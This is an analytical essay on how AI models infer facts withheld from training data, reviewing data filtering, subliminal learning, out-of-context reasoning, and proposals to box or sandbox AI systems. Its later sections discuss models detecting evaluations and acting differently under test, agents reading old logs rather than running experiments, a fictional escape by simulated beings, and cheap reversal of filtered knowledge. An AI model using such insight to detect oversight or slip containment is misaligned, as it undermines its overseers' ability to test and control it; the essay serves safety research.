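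Zahavy counts proving a theorem as deduction, so he could accept all of these results without changing his mind. But finding a long proof usually means inventing definitions and intermediate claims, and Zahavy writes that mathematics needs the abductive jump too. If the Erdős disproof introduced new abstractions, even small ones, "structurally incapable" is too strong. Ian Leslie, who welcomed Zahavy's paper in his newsletter The Ruffian, complains that sceptics redefine reasoning whenever AI succeeds at it, and that enthusiasts answer every failure with an unfalsifiable "not yet".

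Mathematics still differs from physics in two relevant ways. Mathematicians had already posed the famous problems, so the systems did not have to decide what needed explaining. A computer can also check a proof without new observations. Einstein had to choose his own problem, and apart from Mercury's orbit he had little to check his answer against until astronomers photographed the eclipse of 1919.

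## What models infer from training data that does not state it

talkie learned about Roosevelt's laws because its filter missed some documents, and a better filter could have prevented that. But a model might also work out a missing fact from text that the filter was right to keep. Suppose a developer deletes every statement of Kepler's third law but keeps a table of the planets' distances and periods. No sentence in the training data now states the law, yet BACON's method can recover it from four rows of the table.

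Information can therefore leak either because a filter misses text that states a fact or because a model can infer the fact from text that doesn't state it. Inferring a fact this way is the same kind of task as recovering a law from observations, except that the observations are scattered across many documents.

### Text that filters miss

A model can learn a surprising amount from very little data on a subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that researchers could get basic French out of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, even though it was trained on English documents that only occasionally contained a few words of French. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents has to either leave the French in or discard useful English with it.

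Paraphrases of test questions are also hard to filter out. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", meaning text that poses the same problem as a test question in different words. Every question in a set of basic programming exercises had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a harder set, even though Olmo's developers had already filtered the data for test questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the duplicates, none removed more than 6.5% of them.

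Training on duplicates also improved performance on questions that had no duplicates in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues split 250 reasoning problems in half and trained three models on ordinary data mixed with reworded versions of one half. They used about as many duplicates per question as they had found in Olmo's data. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without duplicates. A model can therefore learn more from a few missed documents than the particular answers they contain.

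### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave the first clear demonstration that a model can infer facts its training data never states. They gave five cities random codes, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per coded city, giving its distance or compass direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance, then rounded the result.

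Afterwards, the researchers asked the model which city each code stood for, without showing it any distances. It gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also often pick out a typical local food when the other four options came from neighbouring countries.

A distance from a known city places the unknown one on a circle. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance determines which is right. The typical error in each distance was about 120 kilometres, so an ideal analysis of all roughly 500 distances would locate the city to within about 10 kilometres. The model had far more information than it needed, and its failures came from how it used it.

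Some failures came from the model's prior. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, about 350 kilometres away, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues chose five famous cities to avoid this problem, so the 56% success rate applies to favourable cases. The prompt also stated that the codes stood for cities. The model had already learned about Paris from earlier training and only had to connect the code to it. If its developers had removed all mention of Paris from the training data, the model could not have named the city.

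Another experiment was closer to finding a law. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. The model could then write a correct definition of most of them, including x + 14, and could calculate inputs from outputs. It had more trouble with functions that both multiplied and added. In a separate test it learned functions with constants as large as x + 883, which it is unlikely to have memorised. A person who knew that a function added a constant would need only one example to find the constant. The model had about 5,000 examples per function, but the researchers did not test how few it needed.

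The researchers also trained models on single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips. When asked directly, every model preferred the answer 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The strength of this preference revealed which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. Direct questions are therefore an unreliable way to check whether a model has picked up a fact.

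Reading a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached an inference. GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline when up to 200 of the distance statements were in the prompt instead of the training data. It had apparently made the inference during training, where it left no written steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" for conclusions that require real reasoning when none of it appears in the text the model is working on.

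### From special datasets to ordinary text

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, which suggests that stronger models infer more. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that more pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) helped models generalise correctly from facts added later, but that larger models generalised less well than smaller ones when the amount of added data was fixed. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters, so the trend may not apply to today's leading models.

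In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a simple mechanism behind many of these results. Fine-tuning in effect adds the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal values whatever the input, which pushes the model towards one general concept. That would explain why a model trained on distances can answer questions about food. It suggests that the method works best when the model already has a suitable concept.

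Models can also infer things about themselves or their sources. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on insecure code described its code as insecure. Another model, trained to give nineteenth-century bird names, began to act as if it lived in that century. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can learn which sources are reliable from how well each source's claims fit other training data, and then absorb more from the reliable ones.

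All these experiments used specially built datasets, while a real training set mixes relevant clues with a vast amount of unrelated text. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) is more realistic in this respect. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers set aside the sentences that directly showed the pattern and estimated which of the remaining sentences had most influenced the models' grasp of it. For every pattern and all five models tested, retraining without the 60,000 most influential sentences reduced accuracy more than retraining without a comparable random group. Models can therefore learn a rule partly from ordinary sentences that don't contain it.

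### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that looks similar but works differently, which they called subliminal learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo describe the experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). A "teacher" model with a preference for a particular animal generated data, and the researchers filtered out all references to the animal. A "student" model trained on this data still acquired the same preference. The main experiments used sequences of numbers, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the effect also appeared with computer code and written reasoning.

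The original experiments found no transfer between models that started from different weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. The theoretical explanation is that copying a teacher's outputs pulls a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher in general. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small amount d. Its outputs then change by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student with the same starting weights has the same J, and one step of training on the teacher's outputs changes its weights by about ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

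d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the outputs have nothing to do with animals. With different starting weights, the student has a different J, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

Tang and colleagues found that transfer through numbers doesn't require a shared starting point, though it is much stronger with one. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

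| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of these models had only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. In a second set-up, students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The probabilities for animal names transmitted much of the preference.

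It is still unclear how number sequences carry a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives evidence that the effect depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. In some of Tang and colleagues' models, however, matching how often the teacher used each number reproduced much of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a student must share the internal structures that turned the teacher's bias into a particular pattern of numbers.

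In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher, such as a liking for owls, from numbers the teacher generated. The numbers are evidence about the teacher's weights rather than about the world, and the student can use that evidence because its own weights respond in a similar way. A geographer with a map could identify Paris from its distances to other cities, but no expert on owls could learn from the numbers that the teacher liked owls. Subliminal learning could still undermine data filtering if developers trained a filtered model on text from an unfiltered one. But a preference for one of ten animals takes only about three bits to specify, far fewer than a detailed scientific theory.

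### Removing whole subjects

Filtering experiments test whether a model can reconstruct a subject from the rest of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. Their stronger filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

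The tests used public questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Models trained on the filtered data scored near chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them further on 305 million tokens about the missing subject.

This is good evidence that models of this size did not reconstruct the missing facts from the remaining 91% of the documents. But O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, so they probably removed many indirect clues along with direct statements. The models were also weak by current standards. The unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the full multiple-choice test, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers removed the most guessable questions before making their comparisons.

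O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, so they could still use knowledge missing from their training. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, reduced this ability. None of the safeguards withstood an attack that combined further training with abstracts in the prompt.

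The researchers also trained the filtered models on deliberately false biology, and this often raised the models' scores. They suspect that familiarity with biological terms helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A higher score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out the missing facts.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving related biology, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so they could remove a medical phrase and keep the rest of the page. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one generated the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

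With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps widened as the models grew. If larger models had been rapidly reconstructing medicine from the remaining text, the gaps should have narrowed, so such inference was weak or absent at these sizes.

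Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text improves medical ability without containing medical knowledge. A classifier used to filter out medical content would miss that text. Even direct statements are hard to label accurately across a whole training set, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls a critical challenge.

Models can also quickly regain knowledge that was filtered out of their training data once they are trained on relevant text. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model matched the unfiltered one at predicting medical text after further training on only 100,000 medical tokens, about the length of a short novel. With a different method, which suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, catching up took about 2 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also found that developers' filtering of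 protein models can be reversed with relatively few resources.

These amounts are tiny compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A short novel's worth of text can't contain most of medicine, but a model can learn style and vocabulary from it and so become better at predicting medical text. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts.

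### When a withheld fact can be reconstructed

A missing fact can be inferred only if it leaves traces, meaning statements that would be less likely if the fact were false. If n independent traces each provide d bits of evidence on average, Bayes' rule gives

log₂(odds after) = log₂(odds before) + nd

The coin and city experiments had very different values of d. One flip gives about 0.04 bits of evidence for distinguishing the 70% coin from the 80% coin. Overcoming odds of 1,000 to 1 against the right answer takes about 10 bits, or about 250 flips. One distance to a hidden city gives about 5 bits, because it rules out about 97% of the Earth's surface. Repeating the same distance in different words adds nothing, because the copies are not independent. If d is zero, as it is for an arbitrary password in text unrelated to it, no amount of data will help.

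The prior odds depend on what the model already knows. GPT-3.5's preference for famous cities led it to choose Istanbul over Ankara despite ample evidence for Ankara. Filtering out a whole subject makes reconstruction harder because it removes both traces of the conclusion and the concepts the model would need to interpret any traces that remain. A narrow filter that removes only the conclusion leaves both in place. Even then, a real model may fail to combine the evidence as the ideal reasoner described by the equation would.

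Grammar and dual-use biology may have given such different results because they leave different numbers of traces in the training data. Thousands of ordinary sentences provide evidence about each grammatical rule, while O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts depend on a small share of the training documents. They think filtering works less well against general tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as writing toxic text.

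Physical laws, like grammar, can be inferred from data that does not state them. A developer could withhold an arbitrary code from a model by removing every copy of it from the training data, but to withhold Newton's law of gravity, the developer would also have to remove tide tables, satellite orbits and the periods of the planets.

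## What sparse-data inference means for boxed and sandboxed AI

Developers withhold text from an AI system when they filter its training data, and they also withhold observations when they put it in a box, which limits what it can see and affect outside its own computer. *That Alien Message* is mainly a warning about boxes, with the webcam and the apple as an illustration in the middle.

The story's warning comes in its second half, set millennia after the first picture. By then, the people of Earth can see tentacled creatures moving objects around and making signs to teach them the word "rock". The people conclude that the creatures have badly underestimated them and are not very bright. They work out how the creatures might have evolved, decide that their own universe is almost certainly a simulation on one of the creatures' computers, and begin developing a theory of the creatures' psychology.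 The people also think much faster than the creatures. Between the first exchange of words and the end of the story, half a billion years pass on Earth but only three days pass for the creatures, who never suspect that the people are getting out.

Yudkowsky argues that people who limit an AI's input judge what the input reveals by what they could learn from it themselves. In his story, the aliens' clever thinkers correctly say that there is a limit to how much information anyone can extract from sensory data, but they imagine it is close to what they could manage. Yudkowsky compares this to trusting a fireproof suit to protect against a supernova because the supernova's power is also limited.

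This is a good reason not to call a channel safe merely because its designers can see nothing in it. It doesn't establish how much any particular channel reveals, and the story gives its physicists a lot of data. They have more or less settled the outside physics after five pictures, or 21 million bits. The theory of alien psychology comes much later, after the senders have revealed their psychology through what amounts to a very long film of themselves. The senders take a million years to explain how to reply, which at one picture every ten years is 100,000 pictures, or about 52 gigabytes.

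The people in the story infer the laws of their own environment, the fact that it is artificial, the physics outside it, and the character of its builders. The evidence that a real system could do the same differs greatly across these four inferences, although the plot makes them look like one achievement.

### What a box lets through

All four inferences depend on the condition Yudkowsky attached to his counting argument, that a bit carries no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with. Strictly, this holds only if the two are independent, which is a stronger requirement. If X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and Y is X², their correlation is zero, yet X determines Y.

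For a box, the condition has a useful consequence. Let W be the outside world, C the choices its designers make when they build the environment, and D everything the system observes. If W affects D only through C, then

I(W; D) ≤ I(W; C)

where I(A; B) is the number of bits that A and B carry about each other. This is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. However long the system watches and however clever it is, it can't learn more about the outside than the designers' choices contain.

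Suppose a simulation has 100 possible settings for the strength of gravity. The chosen setting gives an AI inside the simulation at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information about the outside world if the designers copied it from their own planet, and none if they picked it at random. Either way, the AI might measure gravity to ten decimal places, but the extra digits would describe only the simulation.

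Designers rarely know everything that influenced their choices. Yudkowsky imagines an ideal reasoner that searches every simple universe for an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order. Even the aliens' choice of which star to change next would be evidence if it correlated even slightly with something in their world. Someone has to estimate the right-hand side of the inequality, and designers may underestimate it for the same reason the aliens did.

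titotal set a small trap that illustrates the condition. The critique of the falling-apple claim shows a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and invites readers to think about how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. Both pictures turn out to be computer-generated. The apple comes from an animation and the grass from a project in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and according to titotal the code contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. Any regularities in the pictures come from the artist or the renderer, the program that draws the images.

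Animators often move objects along ready-made curves. On a quadratic curve, an object has covered 0, 1 and 4 units at the first three frames, as would a real apple dropped from rest. On a cubic curve, it has covered 0, 1 and 8. A learner could tell which curve the animator picked, but that choice would be evidence about gravity in the animator's world only if the animator wanted the fall to look real.

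Most artists do want that, so a realistic animation contains many facts copied from the real world. Apples have stalks, solid things cast shadows, and objects fall when nothing holds them up. Artists have no reason to copy effects too small to see, including every difference between Einstein's gravity and Newton's near the ground. titotal adds that people simulating a scene this small would program only the simplest laws that served their purpose. A learner that suspected it was in a simulation would therefore have even less reason to consider general relativity.

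### Its own laws, and whether someone made them

The laws a boxed system is most likely to infer are those of its own environment, because everything it observes depends on them. Agents in invented worlds have found unfamiliar force laws from a handful of noisy trajectories, but they also miss many, and even the best model failed in most of its explorations of LongChang. However, ARIA wrote in June 2026 that scores in its worlds had risen significantly with the models of the previous six months.

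Learning these laws is rarely a containment failure, since designers usually build an environment so that the system will learn how it works. Problems arise when the system can learn the rules from an easier source. In ARIA's early runs, agents that could see old logs or shared working directories sometimes consulted previous attempts instead of running new experiments, so ARIA began to sandbox the runs. An old log can contain more information about the hidden rules than many experiments would provide, and reading it takes little intelligence. For present systems, oversights like this are probably a bigger problem than subtle inference from pixels.

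Inferring that an environment is artificial is harder, because a system that has only ever known one world has nothing to compare it with. If space in that world comes in small squares, the world might be a simulation designed to save computation, or its natural physics might work that way. By Bayes' rule, the squares are evidence of an artificial world only if they are more likely there than in a natural one, and to judge that, the system would need some idea of what natural worlds are like. The people in *That Alien Message* get unmistakable evidence, because stars scattered across the galaxy change with exactly the timing needed for their light to reach Earth at regular intervals.

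Current language models do recognise artificial settings, but having read about software, experiments and tests of AI gives them a great advantage. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared with 72% for its predecessor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses more recent testing in which a model often considered that it might be in an evaluation.

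To judge how well a model recognizes tests, we need to know both how often it identifies them correctly and how often it mistakes ordinary tasks for tests. If it flagged 80% of tests but also 40% of ordinary tasks, a flag would only double the odds that a task was a test, which is one bit of evidence.

Models also misjudge whether they are in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Claude Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that real people were part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had internet access by mistake, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without it. A model's belief that its surroundings are artificial may therefore come from its instructions or a bad argument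 rather than from an inference about the surroundings themselves.

Such a belief can still spoil a test, whether or not it is true. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

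### The physics and the people outside

How much a boxed AI can learn about the physics outside depends mostly on whether it can observe the outside world. A webcam would let it do so, as would the pictures in Yudkowsky's story, which show objects in the senders' world. As the earlier calculations showed, three frames reveal almost nothing about the cause of gravity, but a long and varied recording could reveal far more.

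A system inside a simulation with invented laws can't directly observe the physics outside it. Any universal computer can run the same program, even in a universe with completely different physics. If the program runs correctly, the system will see the same thing in each case, so its observations can't help it decide between those universes, except through clues about who would write such a program. It could infer that the outside universe supports at least as much computation as its own world requires, but this is a very weak constraint on outside physics.

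Evidence about people works differently, and its size in bytes is a poor guide to how much it reveals. One uncompressed webcam frame from the apple video discussed earlier is 921,600 bytes, so a megabyte of plain English, about 170,000 words or two novels, is only slightly larger than one frame and much smaller than three.

The frames reveal little about the people who made the camera. The three colour channels hint at what kind of eyes they have, but such hints are unreliable. In *That Alien Message*, each cell of the picture has four groups of 8 bits, and everyone first assumes that the aliens see four primary colours. Later analysis shows that these "colours" do more than describe surfaces.

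Two novels, by contrast, describe what people want and what they hide from each other, and a person chose every word with other people in mind. Source code also contains evidence about people, though less directly, because programmers name things, leave comments for colleagues and guard against the mistakes they expect each other to make. They also write most of their numbers in base ten, which is a small clue that people have ten fingers.

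A learner that had never encountered a language might learn little from either file. Scholars still can't read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but its surviving texts contain only several thousand signs. A megabyte would be over a hundred times as much, and we don't know how much a superintelligence could work out from it.

A system that has already learned about people can infer much more about them from sparse data. GPT-3.5 could identify Paris from its distances to other cities because it had already learned geography. Similarly, a model trained on text about millions of people could infer a lot about one more person from a few pages. A narrow channel is therefore a much weaker safeguard against a system with this prior knowledge, and today's language models have a great deal of it.

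### Raising an AI in a simbox

One response is to keep the system ignorant from the start. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes training and testing human-level AI in simulation sandboxes, or "simboxes". The simulated worlds would be low-tech, with no computers and no words for computation or simulation. The simplest version would be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones would resemble elaborate video games.

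The simulation would have magic instead of technology, so developers could see whether a type of agent was inventive and what it did with great power. In one proposed final test, an agent that had won control of its world would choose between keeping that power and giving up its life to bring all the other agents back. Human judges would score its conduct. Information would generally flow only out of the simulation, so the agents would not learn that anyone was judging them.

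Cannell answers the fear of a superintelligence in a box by arguing that a real agent, with limited computing power, is "completely constrained by its training data". If Einstein had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato, and more likely a farmer. Much of the evidence on learning from sparse data supports this argument, but "completely" is too strong because design also matters. For example, whether the orbit-predicting networks came closer to Kepler's account or Newton's depended on their design.

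The plan also assumes that the worlds themselves give little away, and this seems to me to be its weakest point.

Human writers would design the worlds, and language models would fill in the details, down to individual characters and blades of grass. In terms of the inequality above, the designers' choices would draw on a large part of human literature. An agent that spent its life talking to such characters could learn a good deal about the people whose writing had trained the language model, even if no character mentioned a computer. *Blog post review* (2022), a mostly sympathetic assessment of the proposal, asks how much fiction security-minded people would have to write to fill many rich worlds safely.

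Agents with no word for simulation might also arrive at something like the idea. Cannell worries most that they will come to believe life is a test with a reward afterwards, which would give them a reason to behave well whatever their real values were. Cannell observes that human societies have repeatedly developed such beliefs, and that they would be closer to the truth for simulated beings. This is hard to reconcile with the assurance that the agents would lack the necessary concepts, because people came to believe in divine judgement without computers and without measurements that singled it out. Cannell suggests writing philosophies for the agents that don't link an afterlife to altruism, and cites Confucianism as an encouraging precedent.

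A comment on *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research* objects more generally that an AI could infer it was in a simulation and behave differently there. The commenter considers an adequate sandbox intractable on its face. That seems too sweeping for an agent with no information about an outside world, but it is reasonable for one that has learned from human text.

### What ignorance costs

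Even in a perfectly sealed simbox, an agent might behave differently than it would elsewhere. *Blog post review* describes a conflict between containment and the realism a good test needs. A small simulated village might be enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but not to show how an agent treats outsiders. An agent might seem unambitious only because its world has few resources. If the world appears to have vast resources, the agent may try to use more of them than the simulation can compute.

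The video generators described earlier had a similar weakness, since they predicted motion well only within their training range. Agents that behave well in a magical village might likewise fail to behave well outside it, but nobody has tested this with the kind of agents Cannell has in mind.

Cannell expects the extra cost to be low because simboxing adds only one training run, the final one outside the box. With 20 runs of equal size, that adds 5%. But the last run may be much larger than the others. If it costs as much as all the exploratory runs together, running it both inside and outside the box raises the total cost by half. *Blog post review* also expresses doubt that simboxes are a competitive way to train AI, and predicts that the approach will fail by default, either because of computing costs or because systems are released after too little testing.

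A more basic problem is that withholding knowledge makes an agent less useful. An agent from a world without computers can't write software or read a medical paper. A similar proposal, *A way to make solving alignment 10 000 times easier*, also excludes computers, programming and any mention of AI, and the discussion under it raises the question of how far an agent could improve itself without some version of programming. To get a useful product, developers would have to train the same design again on human knowledge. Cannell accepts this, since the tests are meant to evaluate designs more than individual agents. But the system people eventually used would know everything the simbox had withheld, and its behavior would still need testing.

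Leading developers have done roughly the reverse, training models on human text and then restricting the models' access to the world. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The change followed a series of incidents, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). This limits what a model can look up or affect during training, but it hides very little about physics or people from a model already trained on much of what people have written about both.
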